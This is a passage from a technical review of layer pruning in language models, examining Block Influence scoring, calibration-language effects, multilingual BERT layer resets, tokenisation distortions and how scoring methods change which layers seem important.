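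A constructed worst case is weak evidence about ordinary models, so the paper also tests trained ones. In OLMo, layer 16 has a low Block Influence, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Across the middle 28 layers of three models, the correlation between a layer's score and the accuracy lost without it was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. The paper also reports that cosine similarity misranked a layer in 93.8% of cases. This figure is less serious than it sounds, because it includes errors of a single place, and a random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong about 96% of the time. Under the paper's stricter count, which includes only substantial errors, the share was 53.6%.

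Cosine similarity also ignores length. A layer that doubled the vector would have a Block Influence of 0, even though everything later layers added would count for half as much. *SimDiff* (2026) therefore combines cosine similarity with measures of how far the vector moves.

Choosing layers by Block Influence is still better than choosing at random in many cases. When Shopkhoev and colleagues removed groups of eight layers from Llama 3 8B, removing the group with the smallest cosine distance left the model with the highest accuracy. In *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026), choosing layers with low Block Influence also beat random choice, although that method shrinks only the feed-forward part of each chosen layer and keeps the rest.

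A weakness of measuring accuracy directly is that the choice of layers depends heavily on the calibration text. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B and averaged its scores on eight English benchmarks. Choosing by accuracy on a mixture of those benchmarks' training questions gave an average of 65.0, compared with 60.1 for cosine similarity. Choosing by accuracy on general web text gave only 50.2, while cosine similarity stayed at about 60 whichever text they used.

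Retraining can also hide a poor choice of layers. In the same study, fine-tuning made even random removal of a quarter of the layers competitive. An experiment that tests the model only after retraining may therefore provide little evidence about whether the layers were well chosen.

### Calibration text in another language

Block Influence may be stable across English texts, but it changes when the text is in another language. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (Pandhare and Dhoka, 2026) tested this in three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (28 layers), Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) and Gemma-2-2B (26 layers).

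Pandhare and Dhoka took Wikipedia articles in English, Hindi, Marathi and Tamil, with 200 per language for calibration and another 200 for testing. Each selection of layers used 150 passages. An English-only selection drew all of them from English, while a balanced one drew 50 each from English, Hindi and Marathi and averaged the three scores for each layer. They left Tamil, which has a different script and belongs to a different language family, out of the balanced selection to test whether balancing helps a language not used to choose the layers. They then removed the 2, 4 or 6 layers with the lowest scores, without retraining, and measured perplexity. They repeated each selection with five different samples of passages.

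They set the last layer aside and divided the rest into thirds. In the late third, Block Influence was 20.7% to 55.5% higher for the Indian languages than for English. This gap was larger than in the middle third for every model and language. For Hindi in Qwen, for example, it was 51% in the late third and about 2% in the middle third.

This fits the three-stage account, in which late layers produce the output language. The support is indirect because Block Influence measures how far a layer turns the vector, but not in which direction. All three Indian languages also use non-Latin scripts. Because the comparison includes no other language written in Latin script, such as Spanish, the study cannot separate the effect of script from the effect of not being English.

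The overall layer rankings were similar in every language, with correlations of 0.898 to 0.982 between English and the others. But only the few lowest-scoring layers are removed, and small differences in score change their order. Llama's two lowest-scoring layers (counting from 0) were 12 and 13 on English text, 12 and 14 on Hindi text, and 11 and 12 on Marathi and Tamil text.

Choosing layers using text in only one language can bias a comparison of monolingual and cross-lingual losses. Suppose a researcher uses English text to find "unimportant" layers, removes them, and sees performance drop more in Hindi than in English. Part of that gap may arise because the English text underrated late layers that are more active in Hindi, so the gap would not by itself show that Hindi is more fragile in general.

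Balancing the calibration text helped two of the three models:

- **Qwen.** With two layers removed, both selections were identical, and with four they were nearly so. With six, English-only selection included late layer 26 and balanced selection took layer 13 instead. English-only selection left perplexity 1.45 times as high in Hindi, 1.50 times in Marathi and 1.37 times in Tamil.
- **Gemma.** Balanced selection was better at every depth and in every Indian language, including Tamil. English-only selection left perplexity 1.19 to 1.61 times as high.
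- **Llama.** With two layers removed, balanced selection took layer 14 instead of layer 13. English-only selection was worse for Hindi (1.64 times the perplexity) and Marathi (3.10 times), but balanced selection made Tamil perplexity about 17.5 times as high as English-only selection did. With four or six layers removed, both selections were identical.

Exchanging one layer for its neighbour helped two languages but severely hurt a third. Averaging scores over several languages protects a language left out of the average only if it needs the same layers as the languages in it.

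### Random sets as controls

A selection method should at least do better than chance, so Pandhare and Dhoka also removed ten random sets of each size. The table gives the average rise in perplexity over Hindi, Marathi and Tamil, in percent:

| Model | Layers removed | English-only selection | Balanced selection | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 72.8 |
| | 4 | 20.7 | 20.4 | 1,122 |
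| | 6 | 88.9 | 30.8 | 18,100,000 |
| Llama | 2 | 1,462 | 2,694 | 430 |
| | 4 | 906,000 | 906,000 | 313,000 |
| | 6 | 876,000 | 876,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Gemma | 2 | 50.8 | 16.8 | 199 |
| | 4 | 78.5 | 34.2 | 74,800 |
| | 6 | 242 | 132.5 | 211,000,000 |

In Qwen and Gemma, both selections did far better than the random average. In Llama, both did worse than the random average with two and four layers removed. One very harmful set can dominate an average of ten, so the last column probably overstates the harm from a typical random set. If so, Llama's result is stronger evidence against Block Influence, because the selected layers did worse than even an inflated average.

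Llama has only 16 layers, so removing two cuts an eighth of the model and removing six cuts more than a third. Removing four raised perplexity to thousands of times its normal level. We can learn very little about which layers matter for Hindi by comparing two models in that state, so only the two-layer row for Llama is worth interpreting.

A control needs more than one random set of layers. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7 across three trials of removing four random layers from Mistral. Removing four layers from the end of the stack gave a perplexity of 62. With only one random trial for comparison, a researcher could have concluded that the last layers were either unusually important or unusually dispensable.

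Testing a claim that some layers are specific to translation requires random sets with the same number of layers as the chosen set, measured on the same tests. If the claim is right, removing the chosen layers should produce a wider gap between the translation loss and the monolingual loss than removing most of the random sets does. It also helps to choose the layers on one set of texts and measure the losses on another, as Pandhare and Dhoka did, because layers chosen and tested on the same texts may look specialised partly by luck.

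The models in Pandhare and Dhoka's study predicted Hindi text from Hindi text and Tamil text from Tamil text, so every test was monolingual and only the calibration text crossed languages. The results show that the language of the calibration text can change which layers a researcher removes. The study did not test how removing layers affects translation, and its results do not show whether a model that predicts Tamil badly has lost its ability to understand Tamil or to write it.

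English calibration text may be good enough when pruning is mild. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) tested this in seven languages and found that English text remained competitive while the model kept a moderate share of its experts, but fell behind faster as more were removed. The study removed experts from the feed-forward parts and left every layer in place, so the result applies only loosely to layer removal.

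### A larger model

*SliMOO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a single ranking of layers can preserve one ability and destroy another. Its evidence comes from Llama 3.1 70B, a model more than ten times as large as Pandhare and Dhoka's. Removing a quarter of the layers by Block Influence lowered the model's MMLU score only from 78.5 to 77.8, but lowered its score on school mathematics from 80.8 to 12.7.

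Their method treats each task as a separate objective:

1. Sweep the layers one at a time and record how much each removal changes the model's next-token predictions on each task.
2. Generate sets of layers to remove, favouring layers that scored low in the sweep.
3. Score each set on every task, keep those that no other set matches or beats on all tasks at once, and vary them to produce the next round.

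The sweep guides the search but can't determine which layers to remove together, because the harm from removing several layers is not the sum of the harms from removing each one alone. This search removed the same number of layers from Llama 3.1 70B and left the mathematics score at 54.0, though with a somewhat lower MMLU score of 74.1. Both models had lost a quarter of their layers, so a statement such as "mathematics collapses after 25% of the layers are removed" means little without the list of layers.

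For a multilingual test on Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues replaced the tasks with four languages and again removed a quarter of the layers. They measured perplexity on web text:

| Language | Intact model | Block Influence (ShortGPT) | EvoPress | SliMOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.19 | 17.75 | 16.01 | 14.69 |
| Spanish | 9.81 | 10.56 | 10.18 | 9.81 |
| French | 6.56 | 8.75 | 8.22 | 7.62 |
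| German | 6.94 | 9.31 | 8.89 | 8.62 |

SliMOO did best in all four languages. Its reported Spanish perplexity equals the intact model's, but Li and colleagues write that every method raised perplexity, so that entry may be a misprint. They do not make clear whether the two rival methods chose layers using the same four-language text. If those methods used only English text, part of SliMOO's advantage could come from its calibration text rather than its search.

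No language collapsed here as Tamil did in the small Llama. With Block Influence, perplexity rose by about 46% in English, 8% in Spanish, 33% in French and 34% in German, so removing a quarter of the layers does not always hurt other languages more than English. But these are four European languages in the same script, and SliMOO's calibration used text from each, so the test included no held-out language like Tamil. The test again measured perplexity within each language, with no translation and no random sets of layers for comparison.

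Li and colleagues also excluded the first two and last two layers of every model from removal because those layers are usually sensitive. Tamo and colleagues retrained the last two layers of Qwen3-32B to make the model reply in the right language. Because the search excluded those layers, it could not test whether the model needs them for that.

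## How to compare monolingual and cross-lingual losses

After removing layers, a researcher has four scores: the intact model's and the damaged model's score on a monolingual task, and the same two scores on a cross-lingual task. The damaged model usually does worse on both, so what matters is whether the cross-lingual loss is larger than the monolingual one. The simplest measure is the difference in losses:

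difference = (cross-lingual score before − after) − (monolingual score before − after)

A positive result means that the cross-lingual task lost more points. If the two tasks start from different scores, the relative losses (each loss as a share of the intact score) matter too, because they can rank the tasks differently. For example, if English question-answering falls from 90 to 80 and translation falls from 40 to 32, translation has lost fewer points (8 against 10) but a larger share of its score (20% against 11%). A claim that the missing layers mattered more for the cross-lingual task is much safer when both measures support it.

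### The multilingual BERT experiment

The standard example of this comparison is *First Align, then Predict* (Muller, Elazar and colleagues, 2021). It is now mostly of historical interest because it tests multilingual BERT, a 12-layer encoder trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. An encoder reads a whole text at once and computes a vector for each token, but does not generate text. A small added component turns the vectors into labels.

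The experiment had four steps:

1. Reset two neighbouring layers to random weights and keep the pre-trained weights everywhere else.
2. Fine-tune the whole model on a task in one language (English, Russian or Arabic).
3. Test it in that language and in 16 others, for which it had no task training.
4. Subtract the scores from those of a model that had the same fine-tuning but no reset.

The three tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names, and parsing, which identifies the word that each word depends on and the grammatical relation between them. Every score is an average over five runs with different random seeds.

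In parsing with English training, the intact model scored 88.98 in English and 53.23 on average in the other languages. Resetting layers 1 and 2 cost 0.96 points in English and 15.77 in the others, so the difference in losses is 15.77 − 0.96 = 14.81 points. The relative losses are about 1% and 30%, so both measures agree. The table gives the losses for each pair of layers, with gains as negative numbers:

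| Layers reset | Loss in English | Average loss in other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.96 | 15.77 | 14.81 |
| 3–4 | 0.66 | 6.51 | 5.85 |
| 5–6 | 0.93 | 3.39 | 2.46 |
| 7–8 | 0.55 | 1.47 | 0.92 |
| 9–10 | −0.04 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| 11–12 | 0.09 | −1.00 | −1.09 |

The English column hardly changes from row to row, while the cross-lingual loss shrinks steadily and disappears by layer 9. Without the pre-trained weights of layers 11 and 12, English lost 0.09 points and the other languages gained 1.00. All 16 improved slightly, but their scores come from the same five fine-tuned models, so the 16 gains are not independent.

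The pattern also holds when the parser is trained on Arabic. Resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered its score by 0.78 points in Arabic and 4.91 points in other languages. The 4.13-point difference is much smaller than the one for English, but the Arabic-trained parser scored only 27.97 in other languages without the reset. The relative losses were about 1% in Arabic and 18% in other languages. Part-of-speech labelling and name-finding also showed larger losses across languages than within one.

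The cross-lingual average hides a wide spread, from 4.05 points in Arabic to 31.84 in Czech. Points and shares also rank the languages differently. Japanese lost 4.36 points and Russian 7.31, but Japanese started at only 11.99, so it lost 36% of its score and Russian 12%. (The per-language losses in the paper average about 17.5, not 15.77. The discrepancy makes no difference to the argument.)

### Is it the language or just unfamiliar text?

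Testing a model in another language also means testing it on text unlike its training data. Perhaps the early layers help with any unfamiliar text, and the other 16 languages are the least familiar. To check this, Muller and colleagues trained the parser on one collection of English text (legal, news and Wikipedia) and tested it on English from other domains. They also tested it on French translations of sentences from the English test set, which changes the language but keeps the subject matter almost the same.

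| Test text | Intact score | Loss, layers 1–2 reset | Loss, layers 3–4 reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, same collection | 90.40 | 1.41 | 2.33 |
| English literature | 77.91 | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| English web text | 75.77 | 2.14 | 2.42 |
| English tweets | 45.90 | 1.97 | 2.75 |
| French translation of the English test | 83.25 | 5.82 | 2.69 |
| French Wikipedia | 71.29 | 7.86 | 4.33 |

Resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered the parser's score by 5.82 points on the translated French, against 0.91 to 2.14 points on the English texts from other domains. The intact parser scored far lower on the English tweets than on the translated French, yet the reset lowered its score on the tweets by only a third as many points. Neither an unfamiliar domain nor a low starting score therefore explains the French loss, which supports a specifically cross-lingual role for the first two layers.

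I would not push the control further than that, and neither do the numbers for the next pair of layers.

Resetting layers 3 and 4 lowered the score on the translated French by 2.69 points, about as much as on English tweets and web text, so the control provides no evidence that these layers have a cross-lingual role. For layers 1 and 2, the relative losses are also closer together than the losses in points, at 7.0% for the translated French and 4.3% for the tweets. The translated test had only 110 sentences, and French is an easy case for a parser trained on English.

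### What fine-tuning and labelling hide

The small English losses do not show that the early layers are unnecessary for English parsing. Muller and colleagues also reset all twelve layers before fine-tuning. Compared with the parser that kept its pre-trained weights, the English score fell from 88.59 to 74.58 and the French score fell from 68.94 to 3.70. A parser can therefore learn most of English parsing from the English training data alone, but almost nothing about parsing French.

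Fine-tuning repairs the monolingual task in this way after every reset, but it has no French examples for repairing the cross-lingual one. The 14.81 points measure the part of the early layers' pre-training contribution to transfer that English training could not replace. Skipping the same layers in a finished parser, without retraining, might make English performance collapse too.

The result for the last layers has a different limit, because multilingual BERT never had to produce Czech. A parser gives labels such as "subject" and "object", which are the same for Czech and English sentences, so the experiment could not detect a late stage that chooses the output language. Layers 11 and 12 were not needed for labelling text, but this is no evidence that a chatbot could answer in Hindi without its last layers.

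The last layers of an encoder may also be poor at transfer. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, retrained XLM-R, another multilingual encoder, and tested 39 versions saved during training. By the end, lower layers often did better than the final one, particularly at transfer. The model also took longer to learn transfer. By step 20,000, it was within 2% of its best score in every language at finding which words are linked, but for transfer between two languages it took 115,000 steps on average to get that close.

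### What holds for decoder models

Later work on decoders, the models that write text, supports a role for early layers in transfer, but not the idea that only those layers matter. In *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each, using training and test data translated from the same English sources. For each task, they trained one adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model) on English examples and another on target-language examples.

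They then mixed the two adapters in eleven proportions and tested every mixture in the target language:

mixture = (1 − α) × English adapter + α × target-language adapter, with α = 0, 0.1, …, 1

If the score stays level from one end to the other, the English adapter already does what the target-language adapter does. If the score rises towards the target-language end, the English adapter lacks something. A dip in the middle means the two adapters solve the task in incompatible ways, even if they score equally well. The scores were mostly level for question-answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not for school mathematics. So whether there is a cross-lingual shortfall to locate can depend on the task.

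To find which layers caused the shortfall in mathematics, Lee and colleagues retrained one third of the English adapter's layers at a time on 500 target-language problems. Retraining either the early or the middle third removed the rise or dip in most cases, except for Qwen in Swahili. Retraining the final third helped least. This agrees with the older result about early layers and extends it to the middle ones, although the layers where retraining fixes the shortfall may not be the ones that caused it.

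The mathematics result covers only four of the 27 combinations of model and language. In the other 23, training on the target language made the model worse than no training, so there was no good target-language adapter to compare with. The final layers' small contribution also doesn't show whether they affect the output language, because the answers are numbers, which are correct whatever language surrounds them.

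*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a question's difficulty from a decoder model's vectors. Classifiers that used shallower layers worked best in languages they weren't trained on, while those that used deeper layers worked best in the training language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) also trained in one language and tested in another, but intervened on the decoder neurons tied to particular languages and found that this did not facilitate transfer. So finding components that respond to a language is not enough to explain transfer.

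The result for layers 11 and 12 of multilingual BERT may not apply to decoders, because decoders also have to produce the output language, which tends to emerge in late layers.

### How to match the tasks

An instruction-following model can take the same test in many languages without fine-tuning, so there is no fine-tuning to repair the loss in one language more than in another. The tests still have to be comparable. In *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2021) removed half the attention heads at random, fine-tuned the model, and found a relative loss of about 2% on English tasks and 5% across languages. But the English figure averages four tasks, while the cross-lingual one comes from a single test of whether one sentence follows from another. That test may be more sensitive to head removal in any language, so the gap of three percentage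 points mixes the effects of language and task. Their comparison of languages within the single test avoids this problem, and there too, removing heads from the bottom layers did the most harm to languages unlike English.

The questions in each language should be translations of one another. Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, has the same 900 items in every language, each with a passage, a question and four possible answers. Parallel items let a researcher check whether the model began to get the same questions wrong in Hindi as in English, which makes small differences easier to detect. If the four scores (two languages, before and after layers are skipped or ablated) came from separate samples of 900 questions and were all near 70%, chance could move the difference between the two languages' losses by about six points either way.

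The monolingual and cross-lingual tests should use the same kind of prompt and the same way of answering. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), for example, presents the Belebele passage, question and options all in the test language, and takes the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Comparing losses on that task with losses on a translation task would confound the effect of language with the effect of writing an answer instead of choosing one.

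**Similar starting accuracy.** Suppose the intact model scores the right answer 3 units above its nearest rival in English but only 1 unit above in Hindi, and removing a layer reduces both margins by 2. The English answer stays right and the Hindi answer becomes wrong, even though both margins fell by the same amount. Models usually start with an advantage in English, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports that this holds even for models trained on equal amounts of text in each language.

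The last requirement conflicts with the first, because making the Hindi questions easier would mean the two languages no longer had the same questions. One compromise is to keep only the items that the intact model answers correctly in both languages, so that both scores start at 100%. Some of the correct Hindi answers will still be lucky guesses or answers the model only slightly preferred, so they are more likely to become wrong when layers are skipped or ablated. Correcting the scores for chance and comparing how strongly the model prefers the correct answers in each language would help account for this.

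### A monolingual control for translation

Translation has no monolingual version, so it needs a separate control task. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* used grammatical acceptability judgements and multiple-choice questions as its monolingual tests. These can show that a component is not used only for translation, but they do not require the model to write a sentence, so if removing layers had ruined translation and spared these tests, the layers might have been needed for writing in any language.

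Copying and paraphrasing are closer monolingual matches for translation. With French and English, for example, the model could copy or reword French sentences in French and English sentences in English. Copying is easy to score and tests whether the model can still write the language, but a model can copy a sentence without understanding it. Paraphrasing requires the model to understand more of the meaning but is harder to score.

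Using both languages and both directions of translation makes it possible to cancel the cost of handling French. If L is the loss on each task, then

specifically cross-lingual loss = ½ [L(French→English) + L(English→French)] − ½ [L(French→French) + L(English→English)]

Each bracket involves reading and writing both French and English once. Suppose that removing a layer lowers scores by 15 and 14 points in the two directions of translation, 20 points in French paraphrase and 6 in English paraphrase. The average translation loss is 14.5 points and the average paraphrase loss is 13, which leaves only 1.5 points that are specifically cross-lingual. A researcher who used English paraphrase as the only control would have reported 8.5. The calculation assumes that the losses from reading and writing add up and that the scores are on comparable scales, so it is only a rough guide.

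### How tokenisation distorts the comparison

Even perfectly parallel items differ in token count across languages. Suppose that each token in an answer has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, and that the answer is correct only if every token is. A 20-token answer is then correct with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and an 80-token answer with probability 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%.

The same arithmetic can by itself produce a large difference in losses. If removing a layer lowers the reliability of every token from 99.9% to 99%, accuracy on the 20-token answer falls from 98.0% to 81.8%, a loss of about 16 points. Accuracy on the 80-token answer falls from 92.3% to 44.8%, a loss of about 48 points. The losses differ by about 31 points, even though per-token reliability fell by the same amount in both languages.

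Such differences in length do occur. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted tokens in professional translations of the same English news text. Relative to English, the counts were:

| Language | Qwen3 | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.54 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| French | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| Hindi | 4.56 | 2.63 | 1.34 |
| Khmer | 6.27 | 8.50 | 2.43 |

A 20-token English answer would take about 91 tokens in Hindi with Qwen3 and 27 with Gemma 3. If each token independently had a 99% chance of being correct, the whole Hindi answer would be correct 40% of the time with Qwen3 and 76% of the time with Gemma 3.

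The assumption of independent, equally risky tokens is too pessimistic. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue from earlier studies that roughly 5% to 10% of tokens account for most of the risk, while the rest are almost determined by the context. If an answer depends on the same four such decisions in English and Hindi, the extra Hindi tokens may add little risk. The calculation therefore shows how large the distortion could be, and real distortions are probably smaller. However, the extra tokens may not stay low-risk after an ablation, since the missing layer may have helped the model finish its words.

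Even when a multiple-choice test removes the need to write long answers, the model still has to read long questions. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the earliest layers (typically 0 to 3) have to join the pieces of split words before the model can process their meaning. Hindi words are split into more pieces than English words, so removing these layers could hurt Hindi more even if they do nothing to map Hindi into representations shared with English. The three-stage account also predicts a larger loss in Hindi, so that loss alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

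Comparing models with different tokenisers can help show whether fragmentation contributes to a loss. Hindi and German take almost the same number of tokens in Gemma 3, but Hindi takes three times as many as German in Qwen3. If removing early layers hurts Hindi much more than German in Qwen3 but not in Gemma 3, fragmentation is a likely cause. This would not prove it, because the two models also had different training data. The same problem affects the finding in *The Token Tax* (2025) that accuracy tends to be lower where words take more tokens, since such languages may also have had less or worse training text.

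Perplexity distorts the comparison in the opposite direction because it averages the prediction loss over tokens. The same total increase in loss on a passage looks smaller when the passage is split into more tokens. For this reason, Pandhare and Dhoka do not compare perplexities between languages. Their intact Qwen model had a lower perplexity in Hindi (3.8) than in English (10.2), but its loss per character was more than twice as high in Hindi.

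Percentage rises in perplexity have this problem too. In Li and colleagues' test of Block Influence on Qwen3-32B, perplexity rose 46% in English, 33–34% in French and German, and 8% in Spanish. Multiplying the logarithm of each perplexity ratio (1.46 for English) by Serval's token counts estimates the loss for equal content as 0.38 in English, 0.45 in French and German, and 0.11 in Spanish. By this measure, French and German lose more than English, and Spanish still loses the least. The conversion is approximate because the perplexities and the token counts come from different texts.

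### Failures that only one language can have

Two versions of a task can have the same content and format but differ in how many ways a model can fail. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) provide an example in *Prune, Don't Merge*. They removed a quarter or half of the experts from two mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters, either deleting the experts or merging them into others, and tested the models on five of a web-hosting company's tasks, with 2,000 items each. Although they removed experts rather than layers, the comparison between languages works the same way.

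For each of the 40 combinations of task and compressed model, they tested whether the change in score differed between English and other languages. Nine differences were statistically significant, and in all nine the change was worse for the other languages. Eight of them came from a single task, in which the model wrote a short description of a web domain in a requested language. The instructions were in English and asked for an answer beginning "This domain is", which the model was supposed to translate. Compressed models often copied those words in English and then continued in the right language, and the automatic judge rejected the answer. English descriptions could not fail this way because their opening needed no translation.

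Language errors can greatly increase the difference in losses. When Rasymas and Kvedaras merged a quarter of Qwen's experts, the share of acceptable answers fell from 98.2% to 97.7% in English and from 92.6% to 55.1% in other languages, a difference in losses of 37.5 − 0.5 = 37.0 points. They estimate that the non-English share would have been 89.7% if language errors had stayed at the intact model's rate, which would reduce the difference to 2.4 points.

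The asymmetry does not explain the whole difference. When they deleted the experts instead, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 17.2 to 11.2 points. They also chose the experts using mostly English text, which could have favoured English, and they cannot separate that effect from the effect of the task's design with their data.

Copying the English opening is a failure for a customer who wanted Indonesian, so the score should count it, but it is weak evidence that the model lost its general ability to write Indonesian. A fairer comparison would test English output in the same way, for instance by giving the model Indonesian instructions and an Indonesian opening that it has to translate into English.

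## How to score a damaged model

In the web-domain test, a rule about the opening words accounted for much of the apparent gap between languages. The scoring method can also change which layers seem important, even when the model, the missing layer and the questions stay the same.

### Three ways to score one question

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, give an example from the MMLU exam: "Which option best describes a renewable energy source?" The options are coal, oil, solar and natural gas. A researcher can score it in three ways:

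- **By letter.** The prompt lists the options as A to D, and the researcher compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters as the next token.
- **By answer text.** The prompt contains only the question, and the researcher compares the probabilities of "Coal", "Oil", "Solar" and "Natural Gas" as continuations.
- **By generation.** The model writes an answer, and a program or a second model checks it.

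Scoring by letter and scoring by answer text are both forms of likelihood scoring, in which the model writes nothing, but they can give very different results. Lee and colleagues found that 22 intact models averaged 63.6% on MMLU when scored by letter and 40.1% when scored by answer text. On HellaSwag, the test of choosing sensible endings, the same models averaged 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by answer text. Both tests have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. A researcher who scored HellaSwag by letter would start removing layers from a model that was already not far above guessing. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, calls a benchmark score "generally uninterpretable" without the details of the evaluation.

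Scoring by answer text also needs a rule for length, because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Solar" a log-probability of −2 and "Natural Gas", which takes two tokens, −3. The totals favour "Solar", which is correct, but the averages per token (−2 and −1.5) favour "Natural Gas". EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes two other rules, dividing by the number of bytes and subtracting the option's log-probability without the question. Dividing by bytes is useful in multilingual work because the result does not depend on how the tokeniser splits each option.

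### The same layers under different scoring

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the damaged models on MMLU in three ways. One method used the likelihoods of the answer options, and another used the likelihood of a continuation of the text. In the third, the model wrote until it reached a final answer.

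Under both likelihood scorings, performance fell mainly when the earliest layers were removed, so the later layers looked largely dispensable. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered performance substantially. The questions and models were the same, so the deep layers looked unimportant because of the scoring.

Song and colleagues infer from the generation result that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency need all of the model's layers. That is plausible, but a written answer can also fail because the model never states a final choice, or states it in a form the checking program does not recognise. The MMLU comparison cannot separate these explanations. The paper also doesn't specify how it removes a layer, so the performance losses it reports are hard to compare with those from plain skipping.

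The same study reports two results that seem to show a division of labour between layers:

- **Retrieval.** The model had to find the right entry among key–value pairs. Removing one of the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, and removing any later layer made almost no difference. In the older Llama 1 7B, layers 8 and 10 mattered too.
- **Mathematics.** On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing single middle or deep layers caused sharp losses. In Qwen3-8B, layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most important, and the worst losses exceeded 50 points.

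Song and colleagues scored retrieval by likelihood and GSM8K by generation, so their results could partly reflect the scoring method rather than a division in which early layers retrieve and deep layers reason. Their own MMLU results show that switching from likelihood to generation can make deep layers look important on the same task. When they scored Llama 3.1 8B by likelihood on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, the largest losses were only 6 to 8 points and came from early layers, with smaller losses from middle layers. This suggests that scoring contributed to the GSM8K pattern, although the two tests also contain different problems. A fair comparison would score both retrieval and mathematics in both ways.

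Tests that require a written answer vary in how sensitive they are to layer removal. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing certain single layers sharply lowered scores on generated mathematics and code but left those on short summaries largely stable. Summaries collapsed in Men and colleagues' experiment, but that model had lost more than a quarter of its layers.

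These results also limit an influential inference from the earlier pruning work. Gromov and colleagues reasoned that a layer's weights are not necessary for storing the knowledge that common question-answering benchmarks test if the model does equally well on them without that layer. Even if that is right, the model may still need the layer to put the knowledge into words.

### Why likelihood scores survive

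He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, offer an explanation for the difference. They removed the feed-forward parts of eight layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its MMLU score fell only from 62.1 to 59.1, but its score on NQ-Open, which tests short written answers to factual questions, fell from 27.9 to 2.0. This drop matters because the questions need no long chain of reasoning.

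Part of the explanation is the softmax function, which turns the model's token scores into probabilities. Suppose the right token has a score of 20 and the only other token with a score close to that has 19. Softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If pruning lowers the right token's score by 2, those probabilities swap and the wrong token becomes the most likely, even though the full list of scores, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, has hardly changed.

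For small changes, He and colleagues derive the approximation

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²)

Here p and q are the next-token probabilities before and after pruning, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart they are. Δz is the change in each token's score, and its variance gives more weight to tokens that were likely before pruning. T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Raising every score by the same amount has no effect because the variance is then zero, so damage comes from raising some scores relative to others.

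A multiple-choice test avoids most of this damage because it compares only the option tokens, at a single step. In Qwen2.5-7B, He and colleagues found that the option letters were usually not among the model's most likely next tokens, but the highest-ranked option often stayed highest after pruning. To write an answer, the model must rank the right token above every other token in its vocabulary at every step. The pruned and intact models were most similar at the first token, then diverged as each continued from its own earlier choices.

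Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model's mistakes accumulate as it generates text, because the model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct tokens before it. Pandhare and Dhoka therefore caution that their perplexity results may not carry over to the quality of generated text.

Likelihood scoring is especially unsuitable for testing whether late layers control the output language, because it can miss answers in the wrong language. For example, a model that has lost a late layer and must translate "fleur" into Chinese might give the English word "flower" a probability of 60%, the Chinese word for "flower" 5% and the Chinese word for "book" 1%. A multiple-choice test that compares only the two Chinese words would count this as correct, even though the model would answer in English. The three-stage account predicts that removing late layers will cause this kind of wrong-language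 answer.

### Answers that a model can recognise but not write

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed individual questions in several languages to see how often this kind of split occurs. They pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B with WANDA, which deletes individual weights, and left every layer in place. The study is therefore evidence about scoring, but only indirect evidence about removing layers.

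One study used 200 questions per language from TyDiQA, a test in which the model answers from a short passage. It kept only the questions that the intact model answered correctly both in writing and when choosing among four answers by likelihood, then pruned the model and repeated both tests. A question was "recognition-only" if the pruned model could no longer answer it in writing but still got it right by likelihood. The share of recognition-only questions was 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

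On these questions, the first token of the correct answer usually still ranked near the top. Its median rank was 3.5, compared with 17 on questions that the intact model had already failed. The model always output its top-ranked token, so it missed the answer even when the correct token had fallen only to third or fourth place.

Lucky guesses can explain only a little of the recognition-only share. With four options, a model that had lost an answer entirely would still choose correctly a quarter of the time, so there should be about one lucky guess for every three questions it fails in both formats. Wen and colleagues found few such questions. Replacing the wrong options with ones spelled more like the right answer barely changed the overall recognition-only share, from 27.2% to 26.5%.

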